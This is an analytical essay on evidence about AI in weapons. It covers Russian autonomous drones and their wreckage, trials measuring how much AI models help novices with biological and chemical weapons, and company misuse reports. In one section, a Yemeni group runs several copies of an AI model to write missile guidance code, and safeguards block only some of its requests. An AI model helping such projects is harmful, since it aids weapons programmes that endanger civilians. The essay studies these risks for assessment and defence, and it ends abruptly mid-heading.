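In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The following year his army tested the Uran-9, an armed robot vehicle, in Syria, where it repeatedly lost contact with its operators. His government adopted a national AI strategy in 2019.

The drone maker Kronshtadt made some of the boldest promises. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a CSIS study, compared them with the company's record. In 2021 Kronshtadt showed a workstation in which AI would take over part of the operator's work in flying the Orion, a large reconnaissance and strike drone. The same year it presented the Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft that would command a swarm of up to ten small drones and reassign them in flight.

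By 2023 Kronshtadt had turned to another manufacturer for help with swarm software, and in 2024 the Grom was still in development. Bondar found no evidence that Russia had ever used such a swarm in combat. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. Russian developers, including some whom the AI company Anthropic has identified, are still working on swarms.

Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down Orions, and specialists who examined the wreckage found none of the advanced computers that onboard AI usually needs. This doesn't quite refute Kronshtadt's claims, because the company said that much of the AI was in the ground workstation. But the Orion flew like an ordinary piloted drone and showed no sign of being able to dodge air defences.

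### Why analysts overrated the Russian forces

Western intelligence agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade, but most experts then expected it to win quickly. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024), another CSIS study, found that experts had grossly overestimated Russia's forces and dismissed Ukraine's chances, and it describes their certainty as no less remarkable than their error. It criticizes analysts for concentrating on Russia's weapons, reforms and doctrine while paying too little attention to Ukraine.

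The mistake affected policy before the war began. According to Cohen and O'Brien, some analysts had argued for years against arming Ukraine, because they thought it would lose too quickly for the weapons to matter. After the invasion, some of Ukraine's allies hesitated to send advanced weapons partly for the same reason.

Several specialists on the Russian military offered other explanations in a discussion that CNAS, a Washington think tank, summarised in a June 2022 article. They mentioned corruption, falsified reports inside the Russian forces, and a war plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and had no single commander. Another specialist warned in War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) against drawing simplistic conclusions about Russian military power as a whole.

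That warning was sensible, since a bad plan can make a decent army perform badly. The failure to take Kyiv was strong evidence of how badly Russia had prepared for that campaign, but weaker evidence of what its forces could do after they had time to learn.

AI probably contributed little to the original mistake, because Russia had far more tanks, aircraft and missiles than Ukraine and analysts could count them. But analysts who relied on displays and official plans would have made the same kind of error about Kronshtadt.

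### What wreckage can show

Examiners start with the parts and then, if the memory is readable, move on to the software.

| What examiners find | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna or modem | An operator can steer the drone | Whether an operator did so |
| No radio equipment | The drone can fly without an operator | Whether it chooses a target or flies to fixed coordinates |
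| Camera | Navigation by sight, or recognition of objects | Whether the camera only sends pictures to an operator |
| Fast processor | Running a neural network on board | What the network does |
| Stored pictures of terrain | Navigation without satellite signals | Whether the drone also chooses targets |
| Trained network with a list of object types | Recognition of those objects | How often it is right |

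The processor that gets the most attention is the Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and machine vision. It costs a few hundred dollars. Finding a Jetson in a crashed drone makes it more likely that the drone had onboard AI, but the drone may have used the computer only for navigation.

Navigation by stored pictures is also much older than current AI. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, the Ukrainian Molfar Intelligence Institute's study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, notes that American Tomahawk missiles already compared camera images with stored ones in the 1980s.

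In August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, reported finding a Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), markings on the module dated it to March 2025. Russia must therefore have assembled the missile after that and obtained the part despite export restrictions imposed years earlier.

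HUR publishes a database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. In January 2026 Bondar found 705 AI-relevant drone parts in it: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57% of the processors. She counted every processor that could in theory run AI, so the figures are better evidence of Russia's access to Western electronics than of how many drones used AI. She also cautions that the parts alone do not prove autonomy.

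The drones examiners see may not be typical either. A drone that hits its target usually destroys most of the evidence, so examiners learn most from drones that Ukraine shot down or that failed to explode.

### The V2U

The V2U is a small winged attack drone with a warhead of about 3 kg. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", was reporting on it by May 2025, and there are hints that Russia had used it since February. On 9 June, HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, published a list of its parts, which included a Jetson Orin on a Chinese Leetop board, a camera, a laser rangefinder and a single satellite-navigation module. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency's claim that the drone's key feature was the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets".

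The drone also had a modem. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that the drone compared its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, but that an operator could take control through a Ukrainian mobile network, using a Ukrainian SIM card. HUR's evidence therefore showed that a person could fly the drone, though it might also be able to choose its own targets.

Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, published a day after HUR's list, called the recognition of armoured vehicles "very achievable" because little else on a battlefield looks like them. But soldiers near the front often travel in civilian cars, which would be hard to tell from other people's cars on camera. Nobody outside Russia knew which targets the network had been trained to attack.

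On 24 May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2U drones had circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards cars and people in the market. One had coloured markings on its wings, which he thought helped the drones recognise each other.

Bondar treats the incident as evidence that the drones chose the target themselves and made decisions as a group, though she calls her interpretation of the wing markings an inference. But the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still had modems, so those at Velykyi Burluk a few weeks earlier probably had them too. Operators watching the video could have sent the seven drones to circle the market and attack it. The markings might have just helped the launch crew tell the drones apart.

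Stronger evidence came from the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025. They had no modem or other means of communication, which rules out a remote pilot. Examiners also reported that the drone ran YOLOv5, a free and widely used program that detects objects in images. Bondar reasonably concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. The qualifier is appropriate because finding the software does not show how well it worked.

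### AI-equipped Shaheds and Molniyas

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran-2. The original flies to coordinates that its crew sets before launch. In June 2025 HUR examined a version numbered MS001. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* describes it as having AI and other advanced electronics. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* gives 19 June as the date of the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system. Because the drone had a radio link, the AI might have been choosing targets or only helping an operator.

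The Molniya is a much cruder drone made of foam and plywood. Civilian engineers and volunteers first built it in garages. (It is unrelated to the small drones, also called Molniya, that Kronshtadt wanted for its swarm.) In the usual version, an operator picks the target and locks on to it. Software then steers the drone towards that patch of contrast in the camera image, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

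On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators said AI had guided it without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, gives their reasons. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Molniyas from the attacks on the city had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas. One computer was unencrypted, so investigators could read its terrain pictures and code, which they said showed the kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

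The lack of antennas and signals almost rules out a remote pilot, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also emit no signals. The code distinguishes AI guidance from fixed coordinates, and investigators could read it only because it wasn't encrypted. Russia could easily deny them this evidence in future by encrypting the code.

Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article, so the public has only the investigators' account of what that drone was doing.

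According to The Insider, the drone's makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it did not get around a building near the petrol station and exploded short of them. The attack is good evidence that Russia was willing to try such a weapon over a city, but not that the weapon worked.

### How much depends on Ukrainian officials

HUR or other Ukrainian officials supplied the parts lists for the V2U, the MS001 and the Monokhrom, most of the evidence on Zaporizhzhia, and the database from which Bondar counted the 705 parts. Ukraine has an interest in this material because it can cite alarming reports about Russian AI when asking for air defences, and American chips in the wreckage when asking for tighter export controls.

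The physical evidence is probably sound, as Nvidia's confirmation suggests. Claims about what the software did are harder to check, but Ukrainian specialists do not always conclude that a drone guided itself. After a Lancet, a more expensive Russian attack drone, reportedly hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, they told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

Bondar's account of the V2U also draws heavily on HUR and Beskrestnov, so when she agrees with them, she adds her own judgement but few independent observations. She is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Some of her other evidence comes from the Russian side, including more than 150 Telegram channels.

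### Numbers and hit rates

Bondar cites a Russian report of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancet launches. She writes that all mass-produced Molniyas have basic machine vision. If so, Russia was using AI on a large scale for the last part of an attack, although launch figures do not show how often crews needed it.

The evidence for large-scale use of fully autonomous drones is much weaker. In May 2025 Beskrestnov counted 30 to 50 V2U flights a day, or 900 to 1,500 a month. That is a lot for a new weapon, but he assumed the Russians were still training its AI. As late as August 2026, Meduza reported that both armies had used machine vision at scale only to follow targets a person had chosen.

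The best-known hit rate is for Ukrainian drones. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes an earlier report in which Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raises the success rate "from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent". Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for Russian drones. Using the Ukrainian figure for them would be a guess, because the two sides use different software and face different defences.

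### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

American intelligence agencies say that each side now counters the other's drones within weeks, but the changes that outsiders can date look slower. The V2U drone stopped carrying a modem between July and October 2025. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Gerans were navigating by stored map images, which made them less dependent on the satellite signals that Ukraine jams.

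That month an adviser to Ukraine's president suggested turning off lights on roads and highways if camera-guided drones attacked in large numbers at night. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that by 2 December Russia was studying how to steer by the Earth's magnetic field. If that works, turning off lights will not help. Outsiders usually learn of a change only after Ukraine captures an example and decides to discuss it, so the true intervals are probably shorter than the public ones.

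HUR's June 2025 description of the V2U seems to have been accurate at the time, but by November the drones no longer carried SIM cards. An officer who still relied on the description might have tried to stop them by blocking the cards. Bondar's account of the Molniya also became outdated. In April 2026 she wrote that its software followed contrast and movement and did not classify targets. By Ukraine's account, Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia in May, and the Molniyas that investigators examined after the July attack could recognise particular kinds of object.

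Software makes this problem worse. A new neural network can remove a drone's need for an operator, yet the drone may look almost the same from outside. If, to use invented figures, examiners took eight weeks to recover a drone, study it and circulate a report, and its makers changed the software every six weeks, the report would be out of date before anyone read it.

Broader judgements can stay accurate for longer. On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, published Stepanenko's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The title's claim still seems broadly right, despite HUR's disclosure of a new drone a week later. One drone does not amount to a revolution, and Meduza's description of how both armies were using machine vision 14 months later supports the claim.

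### Overrating displays and underrating cheap drones

Before 2022, Kronshtadt was the natural company for an analyst of Russian military AI to watch, because it had state contracts, links to a research institute and a stand at air shows. The Molniya had none of these. Its first reported use was in May 2024. The government paid to expand production once the weapon had proved effective at the front, and by about September 2025 Russia was launching more than 2,000 a month.

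Price can also mislead analysts. The basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, and a Lancet costs about $50,000. The Molniya would therefore be cheaper per hit if it hit more than 0.6% as often as the Lancet (300 / 50,000). With better cameras and a satellite link, it costs about $5,000, which raises the threshold to 10%. This comparison ignores the crews' time and differences in what each drone can destroy, but it shows why a crude drone that usually misses can still be worth buying.

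Armies that have invested heavily in jamming could be vulnerable if they underrate such drones. A jammer can cut an operator's link or block satellite navigation, but it can do little against a drone that uses neither. Defenders then have to shoot the drone down or hide from its camera. Ukraine has brought down V2Us with interceptor drones, but a country without interceptors or trained crews would need time to acquire them.

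An analyst who missed the Molniya may overcorrect and treat every Jetson as proof of a weapon that selects its own targets. As with China's purchases, training is better evidence of fielding. In August 2024 Russia set up Rubicon, a centre whose drone operators both fight and teach, and Ukrainian units soon noticed abrupt changes in Russian tactics. Bondar also found that instructors at a Russian youth organisation that prepares future recruits were learning to use machine-vision guidance tools.

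## Tests of how much AI models help with biological and chemical weapons

Ukrainian specialists can take apart a crashed Russian drone to find out what its AI could do, but foreign analysts have no comparable object to examine when a scientist asks an AI model for help with a biological weapon. Most of the public evidence on how much AI models help comes from tests that AI companies and researchers run, often with volunteers. The tests are meant to help estimate uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with an AI model than with other available tools.

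If uplift is large, a state could get some of its CBRN expertise from AI models. But analysts would still learn little about any one state from its access to AI. Almost every government can use a commercial model or download an open-weight one, whether or not it wants weapons, so evidence of access has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Uplift from AI would mainly change how much weight analysts should give other evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of the states able to make a biological weapon have no experienced specialists, compared with 80% of the states unable to make one. An analyst estimates a 20% chance that a state can make one, then learns that it has no such specialists. The estimate should fall to about 3%. If AI let more states manage without specialists, raising the 10% to 40%, the estimate should fall only to about 11%.

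### Three kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The best-known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, helped create. It asks how to solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, even in their own specialities. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested on 350 virology questions from SecureBio beat the average human score of 40%. Two of those models were open-weight, so a state could run them without OpenAI's knowledge. Newer models have since replaced all the models in both papers.

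High scores show that a model has knowledge few people have, but not whether an untrained person would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or be able to act on a correct one. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice might describe the same problem so vaguely that the model gives worse advice.

Some published scores cover only part of the test. The AI company Reflection tested its Beam model on 107 of the 279 questions, leaving out the 172 that include images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam was among the highest-scoring models on those 107. But scientists often have to recognise a problem by sight, so the omitted questions probably came closest to testing tacit skill.

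In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful it was. They can follow up an interesting answer and notice risks that nobody wrote a question about. But these exercises usually involve only a few specialists, who can already tell good advice from bad, and often have no comparison group. Red-teaming can therefore show that a model can give expert advice, but not how much more people would achieve with it. Governments take part in some red-teaming. Anthropic lists red-teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government institute, in one of its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

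Controlled trials measure uplift most directly, because they compare people who have AI with people who don't. In a planning trial, participants write a plan and experts grade it, but nobody carries it out. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and write that it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as of July 2025.

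Participants in a laboratory trial do hands-on work with a harmless substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers who studied real weapons work might break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and could spread dangerous information by publishing their results. The substitute may require many of the same skills, but it leaves out the danger of handling a real agent and all the work of turning it into a weapon.

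### Novices at a screen and in a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on computers, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets that experts had also tried, the novices with AI beat the experts. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

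AI's effect was much harder to detect in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 used the internet with AI blocked. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

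The result is only weak evidence that AI did not help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. The result is about two and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate, using the underlying rate that best fits each explanation. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would now put the probability of no difference at about 72%.

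Other results from the trial were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, but the steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reached a late step had already got through the early ones.

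The two studies are compatible. In computer-based tasks, a novice can often submit the model's answer, and the models working alone frequently did better than the novices using them. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out what the model suggests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, compares the two studies and concludes that AI may help much more with computer analysis than with physical laboratory work.

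The same review covers two earlier studies, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by RAND. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. OpenAI used GPT-4 and RAND used models from 2023, so their results are now mostly of historical interest.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests

Most published tests are about biology. The Anthropic system card that lists the company's work with the government institute has ten sections of biological results, while its sections on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks fit on a single page.

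*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader planning trial run by Amazon. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional attacks, some with an unreleased model and others with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a second round of tests.

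This standard is strict enough that a smaller but real improvement would fail it. For example, people who used the model to revise chemical plans improved the practical parts but not the science, so the chemical results did not meet the standard.

The experts also rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. Yet the model produced no material uplift in chemistry. Perhaps its users could have found enough through a search engine, or perhaps they could not use the instruction it gave.

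These results have little bearing on states because the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios involved a lone attacker with little money. The nuclear scenario involved a smuggler obtaining and moving nuclear material, so it cannot show whether a model could help Iran's surviving scientists design a bomb.

| Test | Who took part | Main result | AI models used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Models and expert virologists | The best model beat 94% of the experts | 2025 models, since replaced |
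| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, at a screen | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | Mid-2025 models, since replaced |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, in a laboratory | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Mid-2025 models, since replaced |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, on paper | Material uplift for radiological plans only | An unreleased model, changed after the test |

### Anthropic's judgements about its newer models

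Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main limit on developing new weapons.

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic was fairly confident that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was not yet capable enough to help already well-resourced actors produce new chemical and biological weapons. In the system card for Mythos 5, released later that year, Anthropic still placed the model below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In the card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged the model to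 be below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

This change matters more for judging states than any of the novice trials, because state weapons programmes are among the best-resourced actors of this kind. But it is the company's judgement of its own product, and the tests it relies on may not be keeping up with the models. In its *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR says the newest automated test it knows of for the higher level dates from May 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8.

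A company could understate such a risk in order to release a model, or overstate it to make the model sound impressive. Its actions are better evidence of what it believes than its statements. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. This must have annoyed many legitimate biologists, and a company that only wanted to sound impressive would probably have avoided it. The decision suggests that Anthropic sincerely believed the risk was real, but it doesn't show that the belief was correct.

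In the same post, Anthropic writes that frontier models could accelerate state weapons programmes, and cites the American agencies' 2026 threat assessment as evidence that such programmes probably exist. Because the post relies on that assessment, it is not independent evidence that the programmes exist.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some researchers think that current models can convey much of what scientists once had to learn from colleagues, and that safety tests understate the risk. Unlike a printed protocol, a model can suggest why an experiment failed, based on a photograph and the user's answers to questions about what they did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through a difficult procedure for recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA.

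Participants in the trials probably also didn't get the most out of the models. Hong and colleagues gave theirs four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use AI and would have a much better model than anyone had in mid-2025.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the opposing case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 2026). She writes that since the 1980s people have expected one new technology after another to let untrained people make biological weapons. She thinks they keep overrating explicit knowledge, and that an AI model's instructions are just more of it. A beginner cannot tell whether the instructions are right, and even perfect ones have to be adapted to the local water, equipment and staff.

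She also thinks that people define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that a model could learn and pass on. Some skills belong to people who don't know they have them. Others exist only in a team that has worked together, and disappear when the team breaks up. At Stepnogorsk, for example, detailed instructions and samples were not enough, and the original scientists had to come and help.

Her other main argument is about integration. Most assessments look at whether AI could help someone design or grow an agent, which is only the first stage. Each later stage needs different skills and can ruin the work of the one before.

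Some AI models learn from genetic data and propose new sequences. Defense One's *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* describes a Stanford paper on using such models to create a new kind of virus that infects bacteria. The article quotes Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist at RAND, who warns that AI could make viral weapons much easier to design and produce. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that an agent is not a weapon, and she would probably say the same of an agent designed by AI.

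Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports both sides. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and people with AI requested the right materials no more often than people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because people learn technique by watching. These results fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. But more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor, so some tacit skills are evidently easier to learn alone than people assumed.

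The history of false alarms is a good reason to start out sceptical, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. Earlier technologies such as gene editing gave scientists new tools but could not answer their questions. The errors that models made in 2025 are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about integration and organisation is stronger, though none of the trials described here tested either factor.

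### What would settle it

Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more people. If about 6.6% succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that each group would need more than 300 people to give the trial a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. A clear doubling would show that models now teach beginners some practical skill, but not whether they help with the later stages.

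A better test would recreate the Stepnogorsk problem with a harmless product. One team would develop a production process, write it down and send the instructions and samples to several other sites. Half of the sites would have a current AI model, and none could contact the original team. If the sites with AI got the process working much sooner, that would be strong evidence that AI can supply what documents leave out. If every site got stuck until the original team visited, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would be largely right. The experiment would take years and cost far more than a question set, which may be why nobody seems to have published one.

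She suggests the cheaper approach of watching scientists use AI in their ordinary experiments and recording where it helps and where it fails. This would also produce evidence about trained people, whom the published trials have mostly left out.

### Speed for states with trained staff

For a novice, the question is whether AI can get them started at all. A state already has microbiologists, engineers and laboratories, so AI may instead help it work faster. Experts need less help from a model, but they are also much better at asking it precise questions and rejecting its mistakes. A state may benefit less than a novice in relative terms, but a small gain may matter more when trained staff can act on it. The novice trials could therefore lead analysts to overestimate or underestimate how much AI would help a state.

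How much time a programme saves depends heavily on how much of its work AI can speed up:

new duration = old duration × (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. As an invented example, suppose a programme would take ten years without AI. If AI doubles the speed of 30% of the work, the programme takes 8.5 years. Even if AI made that 30% instantaneous, the rest would still take seven years. If AI made 80% of the work four times as fast, the programme would take four years.

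Much of the dispute over tacit knowledge is about what share of a weapons programme's time is spent on tasks that AI models can speed up. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that most of the time goes on practice, adaptation and joining the stages together, that share is small and better models will not help much. If models can also help staff adapt a process to a new plant, the share could be large.

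A faster programme would give foreign agencies less warning time. It might also leave fewer traces if staff could solve some problems with a model instead of running extra tests or bringing in specialists. In Russia, younger scientists at the closed military institutes could use a model to help interpret Soviet procedures whose authors have died or retired, though they would still have to practise the work.

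Outsiders know very little about whether AI is helping states develop biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that data on how states use AI in this field is often classified. The lack of public evidence of such help is therefore weak evidence that it isn't happening.

### The State Department on China's toxin research

The American government has publicly linked AI to one state's military biology. The State Department reports each year on whether countries are complying with arms control agreements (State Department, 2025). The report relies on facts from the intelligence agencies, and the director of national intelligence must agree to its text, so its findings do not independently confirm the agencies' own.

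According to The Washington Times (2025), the April 2025 edition said that China's military had continued biological and toxin research with potential military uses in 2024 and was using AI in this work. The Maine Wire (2025) quotes a more cautious passage, in which the department writes that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons. The Washington Times may have drawn on a different passage, but the quoted one is not evidence of use, since almost any country with competent biologists and an internet connection could use such tools.

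In the same passage, the department judges that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. If so, a lack of equipment might hold back a Chinese programme more than a lack of knowledge, and AI would do less to speed it up. The edition covers 2024, when public tools were much weaker than they are now, so the judgement that China could probably use those tools may understate what it could do with today's.

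### The Army's biodefence strategy

The US Army's new biodefence strategy, published in September 2026, states that AI is "dramatically lowering the barrier" to making biological weapons, according to Defense One. Vincent (2026), in *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats*, quotes former Army secretary Dan Driscoll's foreword, which states that adversaries see such weapons as a way to disrupt American supplies, mobilisation and deployment. None of the public trials shows a dramatic reduction in that barrier, though the Army also has access to classified work.

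The strategy's goal is for the Army to be able, by 2035, to fight and win where biological threats are present. Soldiers would get more training, better protective equipment and earlier warning. The Army plans to use AI to search medical, environmental and intelligence data for signs of an outbreak, with people checking the results. It also has portable kits, about the size of a printer, that can identify a known threat or flag a new one in roughly a day, while sending a sample back to the United States can take weeks.

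These kits are a small piece of evidence in the dispute over tacit knowledge. Amina Zeidan, an Army microbiologist, told Defense One that enlisted soldiers who are not microbiologists run the technology unsupervised, using protocols she wrote. Written instructions can apparently be enough for a routine task on purpose-built equipment. Making a weapon, for which no kit is sold, is much harder.

Some specialists think the Army is exaggerating biological threats. Mauroni (2026), in *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, complains that officials and think tanks do this to win attention and money. He points out that the strategy mostly covers pandemic preparation, though news reports about it showed soldiers in gas masks.

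He seems to be right about the contents, but this also makes the strategy easier to defend. COVID-19 exposed real weaknesses in the Army's preparations, and faster detection would help against a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or an attack. The Army would have good reason to buy much of this equipment even if AI gave weapons makers no help, so analysts should not cite the strategy as evidence that AI has made biological weapons easier to build.

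Officials also hope to deter enemies from starting an outbreak by showing that the army can fight through one. Foreign analysts may suspect an offensive purpose, since troops who can operate among dangerous microbes would also be useful to an army that planned to release such microbes. Alison Tamasi, one of the officials behind the strategy, told Vincent that it has no offensive side, but a rival that already believes in a secret American weapons programme is unlikely to believe her.

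## AI companies' records of weapons-related use

Volunteers in a trial may use an AI model quite differently from engineers who are trying to build a missile. Companies that run AI models on their own servers can sometimes see how such engineers use them, because the engineers' questions, code and error messages pass through those servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) is probably the most detailed public account of what a company has seen this way. It covers activity that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases of conventional weapons work and five of biological research.

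Until now, governments, UN panels and outside investigators have mostly learned about weapons work from public sources and recovered hardware, as Ukrainian specialists do when they examine crashed drones. An AI company may see the work while engineers are still doing it.

### Six weapons projects

In four of the six weapons cases, users had Claude, Anthropic's model, help write software or design documents for weapons. In the other two, they used it to buy goods or gather intelligence.

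| Where | Project | Furthest stage that Anthropic saw | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A field test, which apparently failed | How far the rest of the programme had got |
| China | An anti-torpedo weapon for ships | A specification and a proposal of over 200 pages | Which organisation was behind it |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulation, with code loaded onto real circuit boards | Whether the state had paid for it |
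| China | Targeting software for jamming and attacking air defences | A twelfth version, running in simulation | Whether any military unit used it |
| Russia | Purchases of dual-use goods | Requests for quotes, and some orders | Who some of the final customers were |
| China | Intelligence on microwave weapons | Briefings for senior leaders | Which body employed the writer |

Most of these uses are not AI integration, because using an AI model to write a rocket's guidance software does not put AI in the rocket. The drone swarm and the Chinese targeting software come closest to integration, because their developers connected AI models to the products themselves.

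A case that Anthropic lists under surveillance is closer to military use. A user with links to Iran had Claude use public information to compile handbooks on American naval forces in the region, to recommend targets. This would be AI integration in intelligence work if the user worked for Iran's armed forces, but Anthropic does not say which organisation the user belonged to.

### A failed rocket test in Yemen

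The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile and a third missile with several variants. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but let others through.

The group then test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours, its members returned to ask Claude for help working out what had gone wrong, and Anthropic concluded that the test had apparently failed. Their request is strong evidence of a failure, because people seldom ask for that kind of help after a successful test. A satellite might have detected the launch, but it would not have shown what the engineers thought of the result.

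The evidence on the other missiles is much weaker. The ballistic missile's range of more than 2,000 km was only the group's goal. Anthropic found no sign that the group had fielded a working weapon, but it acknowledges that it saw only part of the programme.

Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz writes in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context clearly points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls most of northern Yemen. If so, a 2,000 km range would add little to their reach, since they have already fired missiles at Israel, which is roughly that far away. UN experts have traced much of their missile technology to Iran, so the messages would be more important as a sign that the Houthis want to depend less on Iranian engineers.

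Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude, so the ban probably slowed the work without stopping it. The ban also ended Anthropic's ability to observe the project. An intelligence agency with an informant in such a group might have kept watching for months, but an AI company can hardly do the same, because it would have to keep helping with the rocket or secretly sabotage its help.

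### Targeting software with a Taiwan scenario

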